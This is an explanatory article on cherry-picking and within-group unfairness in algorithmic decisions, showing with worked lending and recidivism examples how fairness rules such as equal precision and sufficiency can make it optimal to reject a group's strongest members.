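# Cherry-picking and unequal treatment within groups in algorithmic decisions

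## What are cherry-picking and within-group unfairness?

Banks, universities, employers and courts use algorithms to help decide whom to lend to, admit, hire or release on bail. Researchers have proposed rules to keep such decisions fair between groups, such as men and women. Most of these rules compare a single figure for each group, such as the share of applicants accepted. That figure can be equal across groups even when the algorithm picks the wrong people within a group. In this literature, cherry-picking means selecting a person while rejecting someone in the same group who is more likely to have the outcome that justifies selection, such as repaying the loan or finishing the degree. Within-group unfairness results when the algorithm does this with at least one pair of people in the group.

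Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, illustrate the problem with a university whose admissions model predicts whether an applicant will be a good student or drop out. The model's precision, meaning the share of admitted applicants who turn out to be good students, is lower for men than for women, which suggests that the model is stricter with women. The law in the example requires similar precision for both. The university refuses to raise precision for men, because it would have to turn many of them away, so it has to lower precision for women. It could admit women who had narrowly missed, but many of them would do well, so it would have to admit a lot of them before precision fell far enough. The overworked staff prefer to admit a few women who are sure to drop out, because this takes less work.

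Suppose precision for men is 75%, and the university admits 100 women, of whom 90 graduate. If women just below the bar have a 60% chance of graduating, the university must admit 100 more of them to bring precision for women down to 75% (150 graduates out of 200). If the staff instead choose women who are certain to drop out, they need to admit only 20 more (90 graduates out of 120). Both plans meet the requirement of equal precision, but lowering the bar produces 60 more graduates, while the staff's plan produces none and gives places to women with no chance of graduating ahead of women with a 60% chance.

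Favier and Calders call their example unrealistic, but it is worth studying because something similar can happen without anyone proposing the staff's plan. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proved that a decision maker that maximises its own benefit under an equal-precision rule will sometimes pick the weakest members of a group. Favier and Calders extended the result to a wider class of fairness measures.

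### From features to a decision

A lending algorithm starts from features, which are recorded facts about an applicant, such as bill-paying history, unpaid debt and past foreclosures. A model turns the features into a score, its estimate of the probability of the outcome of interest, in this case repayment. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the people given a score of 0.7 repay. A decision rule then uses the score, and sometimes the applicant's group, to approve or deny the loan.

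The usual decision rule is a lower-bound threshold, which selects everyone whose score is above a cut-off. Suppose the score *p* is a person's probability of repaying a loan, and the bank gains α from a borrower who repays and β from one who defaults, where β is negative. Lending to a person with score *p* brings αp + β(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above −β/(α − β). A bank that loses as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan should therefore lend to everyone above 0.5. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, presents it as a lesson of statistical decision theory that the best decision rules can generally take this threshold form.

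Using a lower-bound threshold never leads to cherry-picking, at least if the scores rank people correctly. So a bank with good scores and no fairness rule to satisfy has no reason to pass over a stronger applicant for a weaker one. It may still treat groups very differently, because the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, differs between groups.

### The fairness rules on ten applicants

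The table shows three ways a bank could decide on loans for ten invented applicants, five in group A and five in group B. The bank makes the same decisions about group A in all three. The "repays" column is possible only because the example is invented, since a real bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

| Applicant | Score | Repays | One cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off for B lowered to 0.25 | In B, everyone below 0.5 |
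|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | yes | selected | selected | selected |
| A2 | 0.8 | yes | selected | selected | selected |
| A3 | 0.6 | no | selected | selected | selected |
| A4 | 0.4 | yes | – | – | – |
| A5 | 0.3 | no | – | – | – |
| B1 | 0.8 | yes | selected | selected | – |
| B2 | 0.6 | no | selected | selected | – |
| B3 | 0.3 | yes | – | selected | selected |
| B4 | 0.2 | no | – | – | selected |
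| B5 | 0.1 | no | – | – | selected |

The base rate is three in five for group A and two in five for group B. With one cut-off at 0.5, the bank breaks every one of the common fairness rules:

- Demographic parity (also called statistical parity) requires the same selection rate in every group. The bank selects three of five in A and two of five in B.
- Equal opportunity requires the same selection rate among people who have the outcome. Of those who repay, the bank selects two of three in A and one of two in B.
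- Equalised odds is equal opportunity plus an equal selection rate among people who lack the outcome. Of those who default, the bank selects one of two in A and one of three in B.
- Equal precision (also called predictive parity) requires that the same share of selected people have the outcome. Two of the three selected in A repay, and one of the two in B.
- Sufficiency is equal precision plus an equal rate of the outcome among those rejected. One of the two rejected in A would have repaid, and one of the three in B.

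Researchers have devised many bias-correction methods, which change the data, the training or the decisions to reduce such differences. One of the simplest is to lower the cut-off for group B to 0.25. In each group, the bank now selects three of five people, and two of those three repay, so demographic parity and equal precision both hold. Equal opportunity still fails because the bank selects everyone in B who repays but only two of the three who repay in A.

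The last column also satisfies demographic parity. The bank again selects three of five applicants in each group, but in group B it selects the three weakest and rejects the two strongest. This is an upper-bound threshold, a rule that selects everyone whose score is *below* a cut-off. Demographic parity cannot distinguish it from the lowered bar, because a selection rate measures only how many people are selected, not which ones. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) makes the general point that group rules give an individual only a weak promise, because a rate is an average over the population.

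### Two definitions of the right order

Baumann and colleagues define within-group fairness as a condition on scores. For every selected person *i* and every rejected person *j* in the same group, *i*'s score must be higher:

*pᵢ > pⱼ*

A decision rule is unfair within a group if it selects even one person who scores lower than someone it rejects from the same group. This unfairness comes in degrees, because a rule can misplace one such pair or thousands. In what Baumann and colleagues call the extreme form, every selected person in the group scores below every rejected one. They point out that this is the same as an upper-bound threshold, and the last column of the table shows an example.

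Favier and Calders write their definition for models that may decide partly by lottery. Take two people *x* and *x′* in the same group, where *x′* is more likely to have the outcome. The model does not cherry-pick if, for every such pair,

*P(x′ is rejected | x is selected) = 0*

The definition requires a model that selects the weaker of two people to be certain to select the stronger one too. A model that selects applicants at random fails this test because it can choose the weaker applicant over the stronger. The university's plan also fails. The definition does not mention motive, although the same paper notes that the literature has usually treated cherry-picking as deliberate.

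Both conditions require everyone selected from a group to rank above everyone rejected from it. Under the inequality of Baumann and colleagues, the lowest score among the selected must be higher than the highest score among the rejected. Under the condition of Favier and Calders, a model that selects someone must also select everyone stronger in the same group. Either way, the model must use one lower-bound threshold per group, and the thresholds may differ between groups. Lowering the threshold for a whole group is therefore not cherry-picking. Favier and Calders argue that past discrimination or a policy of affirmative action can justify different standards for two groups, but gives no reason to prefer the weaker of two people in the same group.

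The definitions differ in two ways, the first of which is how they treat ties. If twenty applicants share a score and the bank has money for ten, it must accept some and reject others with the same score. The strict inequality forbids this, but Favier and Calders allow it. Baumann and colleagues can ignore the problem because they assume that scores vary smoothly. Real records, however, often contain a limited number of combinations of features, so many people get exactly the same probability. Favier and Calders considered a stricter definition that would rule out splitting ties, but showed that no fairness measure could guarantee a model that meets it.

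The other, more important difference is that Baumann and colleagues take the model's score as given, whereas Favier and Calders refer to the true probability for a person with those features. The two definitions agree only if the score has within-group monotonicity, meaning that within each group a higher score never goes with a lower true chance of the outcome. Without this property, a bank that selects applicants strictly by score within each group can still be cherry-picking.

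### Where the idea comes from

This concern predates both definitions. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argued that demographic parity is inadequate as a notion of fairness, and gave examples that satisfy it but are still "blatantly unfair" to individuals. In one, which they called the self-fulfilling prophecy, a firm chooses unqualified members of a minority so that it can later cite their bad record as a reason to reject the group. They thought this senseless as well as pernicious, but demographic parity permits it. They also described a milder version that apparently occurs in hiring, citing a private communication from Tal Zarsky. Auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates, and the firm takes less care to invite the best of them.

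Unfairness within a group can arise without malice or carelessness. Suppose that in one community the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the most talented go into finance. An employer who looks for talent by recruiting only people in finance will pick the less talented members of that community, even if it hires from both groups at equal rates. Dwork and colleagues trace the error to ignoring who belongs to which group. They also mention a seller who picks members of the group at random and so builds the bad record by accident. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, applies the word "cherry-picking" to these cases and adds his own example, in which a college vets its majority applicants with care but fills the minority's share of places by random draw. This wrongs the hard-working minority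 applicants who miss out.

The bad record can also reinforce prejudice against the group. Favier and Calders imagine a hiring model, built to avoid age discrimination, that picks the worse of two young candidates. A colleague who already believes that young people are lazy then sees the new hire underperform and takes it as confirmation.

Later work treats the weakness as well known. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes an advertising system that shows an offer at equal rates to white and minority users, but picks white users who want the product and minority users who cannot afford it. According to the survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), people can game several fairness rules, and demographic parity is particularly easy to game.

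Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy, individual fairness: treat similar people similarly. To make this exact they assume a distance *d(x, y)* that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and a second distance *D* between the chances that the algorithm, *M*, gives them. The requirement is

*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*

so the treatment of two people may differ by no more than they do. In Fleisher's worked example, two college applicants are nearly identical, at distance 0.01, but the algorithm gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is far too large. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) names the ease of gaming demographic parity as one of the main reasons Dwork and colleagues proposed the idea.

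Individual fairness stops a firm from making arbitrary distinctions between near-equals, which is why Dwork and colleagues say it prevents the self-fulfilling prophecy. But individual fairness and the right order within a group don't imply each other. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores, and a bank selects each person with probability one minus the score. Applicants with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 then have chances of 0.2 and 0.4. This satisfies individual fairness because the gap in chances equals the gap in scores, yet the weaker applicant is twice as likely to be selected. A cut-off at 0.5 keeps applicants in the right order but violates individual fairness, because it always accepts someone with a score of 0.51 and always rejects someone with 0.49.

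This is because a distance has no direction, which Dwork and colleagues intended. They note that the same measure of creditworthiness could serve one advertiser looking for people with good credit and another looking for people with low credit.

Other versions of individual fairness include the direction. Kong (2022) states the principle as a ban on favouring less qualified people over more qualified ones to achieve fairness between groups, which is very close to a ban on cherry-picking. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any notion of individual fairness should compare people and have a direction, for example through an ordering of the possible decisions. Fleisher cautions that existing oppression affects who has merit, so versions that reward merit are likely to reproduce the bias they were supposed to reduce.

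### Other uses of the word

An older meaning of "cherry-picking" is taking only the favourable cases. For instance, a job-training provider that earns a fee for every trainee who finds work can enrol people who would have found work anyway. This is better called favourable selection, which means choosing the cases that look best on a payment formula or performance measure and avoiding the rest. Favourable selection doesn't necessarily put anyone in the wrong order. A provider that takes only the strongest applicants may be applying a lower-bound threshold perfectly, and the complaint against it is about the people it leaves out.

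People also speak of cherry-picking when an organisation reports whichever fairness measure makes its system look best. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, shows how different measures can give conflicting results for the same system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica objected in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend, as were those rated low-risk. Both sides had a point, and when groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can satisfy both standards. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2025) discuss a related abuse, "fairwashing", which means using technical methods to give a false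 impression of compliance. Choosing a flattering measure is a separate subject, since it affects only how decisions are reported.

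## When does equal precision make it optimal to select a group's weakest members?

Equal precision requires the same precision in all groups but lets the decision maker choose its level. Baumann and colleagues showed that the level that maximizes total gain is sometimes below one group's base rate. The best way to reach that level in that group is then an upper-bound threshold, which selects the group's weakest members. The proof first finds the best selection for a fixed precision, then the best precision.

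### For a fixed precision, only the number selected matters

Recall that a loan to someone with a chance *p* of repaying brings the bank αp + β(1 − p) on average. Suppose the bank selects *n* people whose average chance is *t*, so that its expected precision is *t*. The chances then add up to *nt*, and the bank's total expected gain, or utility, is

*U = n × [αt + β(1 − t)]*

The term in brackets is the same for every selection with precision *t*, so each loan is worth the same on average whether the bank lends only to people whose chance of repaying is close to *t* or mixes very strong applicants with very weak ones. If the term is negative, the bank wants to lend to as few people as possible. If it is positive, the bank wants to lend to as many people as it can while keeping their average chance at *t*.

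For any number *n*, the bank gets the lowest average by selecting the *n* weakest people in the group. This average rises with *n* and reaches the base rate when the bank selects everyone. So if *t* is below the base rate, there is some *n* at which the *n* weakest people average exactly *t*. Any larger selection has a higher average, even if it includes only the weakest people. The *n* weakest people are therefore the largest selection with precision *t*, and the best rule is an upper-bound threshold.

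If *t* is above the base rate, then by the same argument the largest selection with precision *t* consists of the strongest people. The *n* strongest people have the highest average of any *n* people, and that average falls towards the base rate as *n* grows. The bank therefore uses an ordinary lower-bound threshold.

The proof assumes large groups with scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. In a small group, the bank may only be able to get close to *t*. The proof also assumes that the bank can choose how many loans to make. If both the number of loans and the precision are fixed, every permitted selection has the same utility, so the bank has no reason to start with the lowest-scoring applicants.

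### Ten applicants and a target of 40%

Suppose a group has ten applicants whose chances of repaying a loan are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The base rate is 0.5. The bank gains 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a chance of 0.3. Without a fairness rule, it lends to the top seven.

Now suppose precision in this group has to be 0.40. Each loan then brings an average of 7 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 = 1, so the bank's utility equals the number of loans. The *n* weakest applicants have an average chance of repaying of 0.05*n*, which reaches 0.40 at *n* = 8. The bank therefore maximizes its utility by lending to the eight weakest applicants and rejecting the two strongest.

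| Selection | Loans | Precision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top seven (no fairness rule) | 7 | 0.65 | 24.5 |
| Everyone | 10 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Lowest eight | 8 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.95 | 6 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 0.35 and 0.45 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |

The bank turns away its two most profitable customers because everyone above 0.40 pulls the average up, and the bank has to offset this with people below 0.40. The four applicants below 0.40 fall short of it by 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, a total of 0.80. The applicants at 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75 together exceed it by exactly 0.80. The applicant at 0.95 alone would use up 0.55 of that 0.80, leaving room for fewer other people. The fourth row of the table is one of the largest selections that include this applicant, and it has only six people.

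Meeting the target lowers the bank's utility from 24.5 to 8. The bank gives up 12 by rejecting the two best applicants and loses another 4.5 by lending to the three weakest.

A lower-bound threshold could not have met the target, because its lowest possible precision is the base rate of 0.5, which the bank gets by lending to everyone. Lending to everyone would be worth 20, so a bank that only had this group to consider would never choose a precision of 0.40.

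### Why a larger second group can make the sacrifice worthwhile

Suppose the bank also lends to a second group, where a cut-off of 0.3 gives a precision of 0.40. For every twelve people above the cut-off, three have a 0.55 chance of repaying and nine have a chance of about 0.35. If the common precision is 0.40, the bank can lend to all twelve, for a utility of 12. If the common precision is 0.50, it has to turn away eight of the nine weaker applicants, and the remaining four loans give a utility of 8.

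Raising the common precision from 0.40 to 0.50 therefore lowers the bank's utility by 4 for every twelve such people in the second group. In the group of ten, the same change raises utility from 8 to 20, a gain of 12. If the second group has twelve people above the cut-off, 0.50 is better than 0.40 (a total of 28 against 20). If it has 120, 0.40 is better (128 against 100), and the bank in effect turns away two excellent applicants in the small group to keep 80 modestly profitable ones in the large group.

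The group at risk must have a base rate higher than the precision that suits the other group, and it must be small enough that the bank loses little by choosing badly there.

### Three simulated populations

Baumann and colleagues simulated three populations, using a gain of 7 and a loss of 3 for all of them. Each population has two groups, and group 0 always has the lower base rate.

| Population | Group | People | Base rate | Precision with one cut-off at 0.3 | Best rule under equal precision | Common precision |
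|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.58 | 0.65 | select above 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | select above 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | select above 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | select above 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | select above 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.63 | select below 0.84 | 0.56 |

In population 1 the two groups are similar, and the bank only has to move each cut-off by 0.03. In population 2 it raises the cut-off for the worse-off group and lends to almost everyone in the better-off group. The bank still selects the strongest applicants first within each group, but few people would expect this outcome from a fairness rule. Baumann and colleagues think it is likely in practice, because when groups have similarly shaped distributions, a single cut-off usually gives the disadvantaged group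 lower precision.

Population 3 is the same as population 2, except that group 1 is a tenth as large. The best common precision falls to 0.56, below group 1's base rate of 0.60, so the bank applies an upper-bound threshold of 0.84 to group 1, rejecting anyone who scores above it. Given the score distributions in the simulation, the bank rejects about 245 of the group's 2,000 people this way. It also lends to about 170 people in the group whose chance of repaying is below the break-even point.

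With the same distributions, whether the bank gains from lowering the common precision from 0.60 to 0.56 depends on the size of group 1. The change lets the bank lend to about 2,400 more people in group 0, which adds roughly 2,500 to its utility. In group 1, it reduces utility by roughly 1,500 if the group has 2,000 members, but by roughly 15,000 if it has 20,000.

In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Baumann (2025) notes that constraints meant to improve fairness can leave some subgroups significantly worse off, and that this raises doubts about whether the constraints are appropriate. Whether such a rule could ever be justified is a separate, moral question.

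### A test on recidivism scores

Baumann and colleagues also tried their method on the records that ProPublica collected about the COMPAS tool. They trained a simple statistical model that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend with 69% accuracy. "Selecting" a defendant here means detaining them. The base rate of reoffending was 0.40 for Caucasian defendants and 0.49 for non-Caucasian ones.

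How readily a court should detain people depends on how bad it considers each kind of mistake. The researchers gave every correct decision a value of 1 and tried three settings for the mistakes. Each pair in the table lists the figure for Caucasian defendants first.

| Value of detaining someone who would not reoffend | Value of releasing someone who reoffends | Cut-off without a fairness rule | Precision at that cut-off | Cut-offs under equal precision | Common precision |
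|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.67 |
| −10 | −1 | 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.92 |
| −1 | −10 | 0.15 | 0.42 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.49 |

All of these are lower-bound thresholds, so within each group the court detains higher-risk defendants before lower-risk ones. The last setting comes close to breaking this order. Its common precision of 0.49 matches the base rate of non-Caucasian defendants, and the court detains nearly all of them. According to Baumann and colleagues, if the non-Caucasian group were much smaller, the best rule would have an upper bound, and the court would release the non-Caucasian defendants with the *highest* risk of reoffending.

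The case for upper-bound thresholds therefore rests on a proof and a simulation. One real dataset nearly produced such a threshold but did not. The COMPAS test does show a less extreme problem. In the first and last settings, equal precision lowers the threshold for detaining non-Caucasian defendants, the group with the higher base rate.

### When ordinary thresholds stay optimal

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, studied the same problem and found a condition that rules out upper-bound thresholds. Take the cut-off that the decision maker would use without a fairness rule, and work out each group's precision at that cut-off. The condition is

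*lowest precision of any group ≥ highest base rate of any group*

If this condition holds, every optimal rule under equal precision uses a lower-bound threshold in each group. The proof is long, but the result of Baumann and colleagues gives a shorter argument for large groups. Each group yields the most utility at the precision it has without a fairness rule, and less the further the common precision moves from that level. A common precision below the lowest of these levels would yield less utility from every group than the lowest level itself, so the decision maker won't choose one. If the lowest level is at least as high as every base rate, the common precision is too, and no group gets an upper-bound threshold.

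Population 1 passes this test because its lowest precision, 0.63, exceeds its highest base rate, 0.60. Populations 2 and 3 both fail, with a lowest precision of 0.51, but only population 3 has an upper-bound threshold. Their outcomes differ because of group sizes, which the test does not include. Passing guarantees ordinary thresholds, while failing means only that an upper-bound threshold is possible. Two of the three COMPAS settings pass. The third, with a lowest precision of 0.42 and a highest base rate of 0.49, fails and came close to an upper-bound threshold.

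Zeng and colleagues also proved what happens when two groups fail the test. Call the group with the low precision the weaker group. If it makes up a large enough share of the population, no rule that uses lower-bound thresholds in both groups is optimal. It is enough for this share to exceed

*2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂)*

Here δ₂ is the share of the weaker group that is more than δ₁ above the original cut-off but below the higher cut-off needed to raise precision to the other group's base rate. The decision maker would like to select these people but would have to reject them at the higher precision. The more of them there are, and the more valuable they are, the sooner it becomes optimal to reject the best members of the other group instead. The formula is very conservative. For population 3, it guarantees the result only if group 0 makes up about 99.6% of the population, but 91% was enough in the simulation.

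The condition always holds if every group's base rate is below the original cut-off, because everyone above the cut-off then has a better chance than the average member of any group. Zeng and colleagues expect this where mistaken selections are costly, as in lending, or where few applicants are qualified, as in recruitment for a small number of jobs. The condition is most likely to fail when decision makers want to select many people, and so set a cut-off that is low compared with the base rates. A bank that gains 7 on a good loan and loses only 3 on a bad one, for example, wants to lend to most people. Similarly, in the COMPAS setting where the condition fails, the court would rather detain many people than release one who reoffends.

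There is a little evidence on how often the condition fails. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to predict 27 attributes of faces in a large collection of photographs, with men and women as the two groups. The condition failed for only one attribute, "Young". But predicting whether someone has a big nose is very different from deciding on a loan, so this result is weak evidence of how common failures are in lending or hiring.

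When the condition holds, requiring equal precision can reduce accuracy only slightly. In simulated data that met it, the best rule without a fairness requirement was right 78.1% of the time in the worst case, and the best rule with equal precision was right 77.8% of the time.

If the test fails, Zeng and colleagues recommended in a preprint considering a different fairness measure. In the published version, they instead warn that their method, which uses only lower-bound thresholds, may lose accuracy. A decision maker can switch measures or accept that possible loss. In the lending example with 120 good applicants in the larger group, a bank that refuses to use an upper-bound threshold can still equalise precision at 0.50, but its utility is 100 instead of 128. Equal precision therefore forces the bank to reject its best applicants only if the bank also wants the highest possible utility.

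### Why sufficiency disturbs the order in all groups but one

Because sufficiency also covers the people rejected, it makes misordering much harder to avoid, even if the common precision is above every base rate.

Suppose a group has *N* members and a base rate *b*, and the bank selects *n* of them with precision *t*. The rate of repayment among those it rejects would be

*f = (Nb − nt) / (N − n)*

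Once precision is fixed, this rate depends only on how many people the bank selects. If the bank selects as many people as it can from each group, the rates will usually differ. To equalize them, it has to select fewer people from at least one group without changing that group's precision. A threshold can't do that, because raising the cut-off also raises precision.

Of the ten applicants, the bank lends to the top seven at a precision of 0.65, and the three it rejects would repay at a rate of 0.15. Suppose the rate among those rejected in the other group is 0.275. To match that rate and keep its precision at 0.65, the bank has to lend to six people instead of seven. It can't choose the top six, because their average chance of repaying is 0.70. It could reject the applicant at 0.65 and lend to those at 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35, or it could hold a lottery for six loans among the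 top seven. Either way, a stronger applicant can be rejected while a weaker one gets a loan.

Baumann and colleagues proved that the best rule under sufficiency leads to within-group unfairness in all groups but one, which can keep its threshold while the others adjust to it. The exception is when the groups' rates happen to match at the chosen precision. Adding more groups tends to make the adjustments larger, and there may be no rule that satisfies sufficiency for all of them.

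In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) dropped the assumption that scores vary smoothly and found the exact optimum for scores that take a limited number of values. They too found that typically at least one group cannot use a plain threshold. Their method combines a threshold with a lottery open to the whole group, so the weakest members might be selected and the strongest might be rejected.

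Benger and Ligett applied this to FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge creditworthiness. The most accurate rule without a fairness requirement had a precision of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers. The best rule under sufficiency raised precision for Black borrowers to 0.91, but it could not use a threshold for white borrowers. On COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, the best rule selected every Black defendant with a score of at least 5, but for white defendants it had to be more complicated than a threshold.

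Accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.8% on the FICO scores and from 81.9% to 81.7% in a test that predicted people's incomes from census data. So someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have little reason to suspect that the rule puts people in the wrong order.

### Does it help to accept approximate equality?

A regulator might accept roughly equal precision. In the lending example, suppose the larger group stays at 0.40 and the regulator allows a gap of 0.05. The bank can then raise precision among the ten applicants to 0.45 by lending to the lowest nine, rejecting only the best. If the regulator allows a gap of 0.10, the bank can lend to all ten, and no one is passed over for a weaker applicant. Allowing a gap can therefore shrink or remove the problem, but a small gap may not be enough to remove it.

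In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) looked for the best trade-offs between a decision maker's utility and fairness between groups, from ignoring fairness to fully enforcing it. All of these trade-offs use thresholds that may differ between groups, and certain fairness measures make some of them upper bounds. This extends the 2022 result to partial fairness and to a much wider range of measures, though other measures, such as demographic parity, do not create the same incentive to use upper bounds.

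Another approach is to exclude upper-bound thresholds from the start. The method in Jiang and Dobriban (2025), *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, chooses at random between several lower-bound thresholds for each group, and approximately satisfies several fairness rules at once, including equal precision. If the scores rank people correctly, precision can't fall below the base rate, and a stronger applicant never has a lower chance of selection than a weaker one, though the lottery can still pick the weaker of the two. Jiang and Dobriban cite an earlier result that group-specific lower-bound thresholds are optimal for a broad family of fairness rules, in which they include equal precision. Population 3 and the second theorem of Zeng and colleagues show that such thresholds are not always optimal under equal precision, so the method may give up some utility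 to preserve the ordering of applicants.

A decision maker can find out in advance whether it faces this choice. Wilms and Heitz show that the best trade-offs depend on the utilities, the fairness measure and how the chances of the outcome are distributed within each group, not on the algorithm's design. A bank with good estimates of those distributions could therefore check for upper-bound thresholds before committing to equal precision.

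## Which fairness measures force cherry-picking, and which do not?

Equal precision can force a profit-maximising bank to reject the strongest members of a group. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false-positive rates never do. (The false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the decision maker selects.) Favier and Calders distinguish the two kinds of measure by testing whether the figure rises when either correct selections or correct rejections increase and the other stays the same. Precision rises in both cases, so if a group's precision is too high, the decision maker can lower it only by wrongly selecting or wrongly rejecting more people, and may lose least by doing so on purpose. Demographic parity instead compares selection rates, which can stay the same while the decisions improve.

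### Dividing a population like a cake

The test comes from fair cake-cutting, a branch of mathematics about dividing something whose parts are worth different amounts to different people, such as farmland, where each plot suits some crops better than others. *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong* (Favier and Calders, 2024) applies this to prediction by treating the population as the cake and each label a model can assign as a player who receives a share.

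In the cake-cutting version of a bank's lending decision, the two players are the labels "will repay" and "will default", and the model assigns each applicant to one of them. An applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying is worth 0.9 to the first player and 0.1 to the second. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz connected cake-cutting with statistical decisions in 1951, but Favier and Calders believe they were the first to use it in machine learning.

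To measure how well the bank does in a group, let *r* be the share of the group that would default and is rejected, and *s* the share that would repay and is selected. Favier and Calders use a population in which half the people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other half have a 0.3 chance, so the base rate is 0.6. If the bank lends only to the half with the 0.9 chance, then *s* = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and *r* = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

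| The bank lends to | Correct rejections (*r*) | Correct selections (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0 |
| The stronger half | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| The weaker half | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.60 |

On a graph with *r* on one axis and *s* on the other, these four pairs are the corners of a parallelogram. The bank can reach any point inside it with lotteries, but no rule can reach a point outside it. For example, tossing a coin for every applicant gives the centre, (0.20, 0.30). When chances vary smoothly across a group, the straight sides become curves, but any mixture of two achievable pairs is still achievable.

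The upper right boundary runs from "nobody" through "the stronger half" to "everyone". On this efficient edge, the bank can't increase either *r* or *s* without reducing the other. The bank reaches this edge with lower-bound thresholds and a lottery among people tied at the cut-off. The opposite boundary, through "the weaker half", consists of upper-bound thresholds.

### Cherry-picking wastes both kinds of correct decision

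Suppose the bank lends to someone with a 0.3 chance of repaying and rejects someone in the same group with a 0.9 chance. If it swaps the two decisions, its expected correct selections rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and its expected correct rejections rise from 0.1 to 0.7. Both rise by 0.6, the difference between the two people's chances. A bank that cherry-picks can therefore always increase both its expected correct selections and its expected correct rejections by making such a swap.

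Favier and Calders proved that the reverse is also true. A model avoids cherry-picking exactly when, in every group, no achievable pair has both a higher *r* and a higher *s*. Strictly, they proved this for models that "almost never" cherry-pick, meaning that any exceptions make up a zero share of the population.

A model on the efficient edge in every group always meets this condition. A model that meets the condition is also on the efficient edge, provided nobody's outcome is certain. This can fail when some outcomes are certain. Suppose a bank lends to half of the applicants who are certain to repay and to nobody else. It never rejects someone in favor of a weaker applicant, because no applicant is stronger than one who is certain to repay. But it isn't on the efficient edge, because lending to the other half would add correct selections without losing any correct rejections.

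### Measures that never require it

Favier and Calders study a decision maker who maximises

*performance − |F(group 1) − F(group 2)|*

Here *F* is the figure that the fairness measure compares between groups, such as a selection rate. Performance can be any measure that never falls when *r* or *s* rises. They proved that an optimal rule without cherry-picking always exists if, everywhere,

*∂F/∂r × ∂F/∂s ≤ 0*

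The two derivatives measure how *F* changes when *r* or *s* rises slightly. The condition rules out figures that rise with both or fall with both.

The reason, in outline, is that a bank that cherry-picks in a group can increase both *r* and *s*. If *F* rises with one and falls with the other, the bank can increase both in a proportion that leaves *F* unchanged. If *F* depends on only one, the bank can increase the other. Either way, it can continue until it reaches the efficient edge. The gap between the groups stays the same, and performance is at least as good as before.

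The table applies the test to five measures, where *b* is the group's base rate.

| Fairness rule | Figure compared (*F*) | When *r* rises | When *s* rises | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | s − r + 1 − b | falls | rises | yes |
| Equal opportunity | s / b | no change | rises | yes |
| Equal false-positive rates | r / (1 − b) | rises | no change | yes |
| Equal precision | s / (s − r + 1 − b) | rises | rises | no |
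| Equal accuracy | r + s | rises | rises | no |

For demographic parity the derivatives are −1 and 1, so their product is −1. For the next two rules one derivative is zero, so the product is zero. (The third row uses the share of people without the outcome whom the bank rejects, which is one minus the false-positive rate.)

Precision takes slightly more work. Write *w* = 1 − b − r for the share of the group that the bank wrongly selects, so that precision is s/(s + w). Then

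*∂F/∂s = w / (s + w)²* and *∂F/∂r = s / (s + w)²*

Both are positive unless everyone selected repays or everyone selected defaults. When the bank lends to the stronger half in the example, they are 0.2 and 1.8.

#### Earlier results on thresholds

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues had already proved a narrower result for courts that decide whom to detain before trial. They measured a court's performance as the violent crime it prevents minus a fixed amount for each person it detains. Under demographic parity or equal false-positive rates, the best rule by this measure is to detain everyone whose risk is above a cut-off that may differ by race, such as 0.2 for black defendants and 0.1 for white defendants.

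Under demographic parity, the court has to detain the same share of each group, so it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each.

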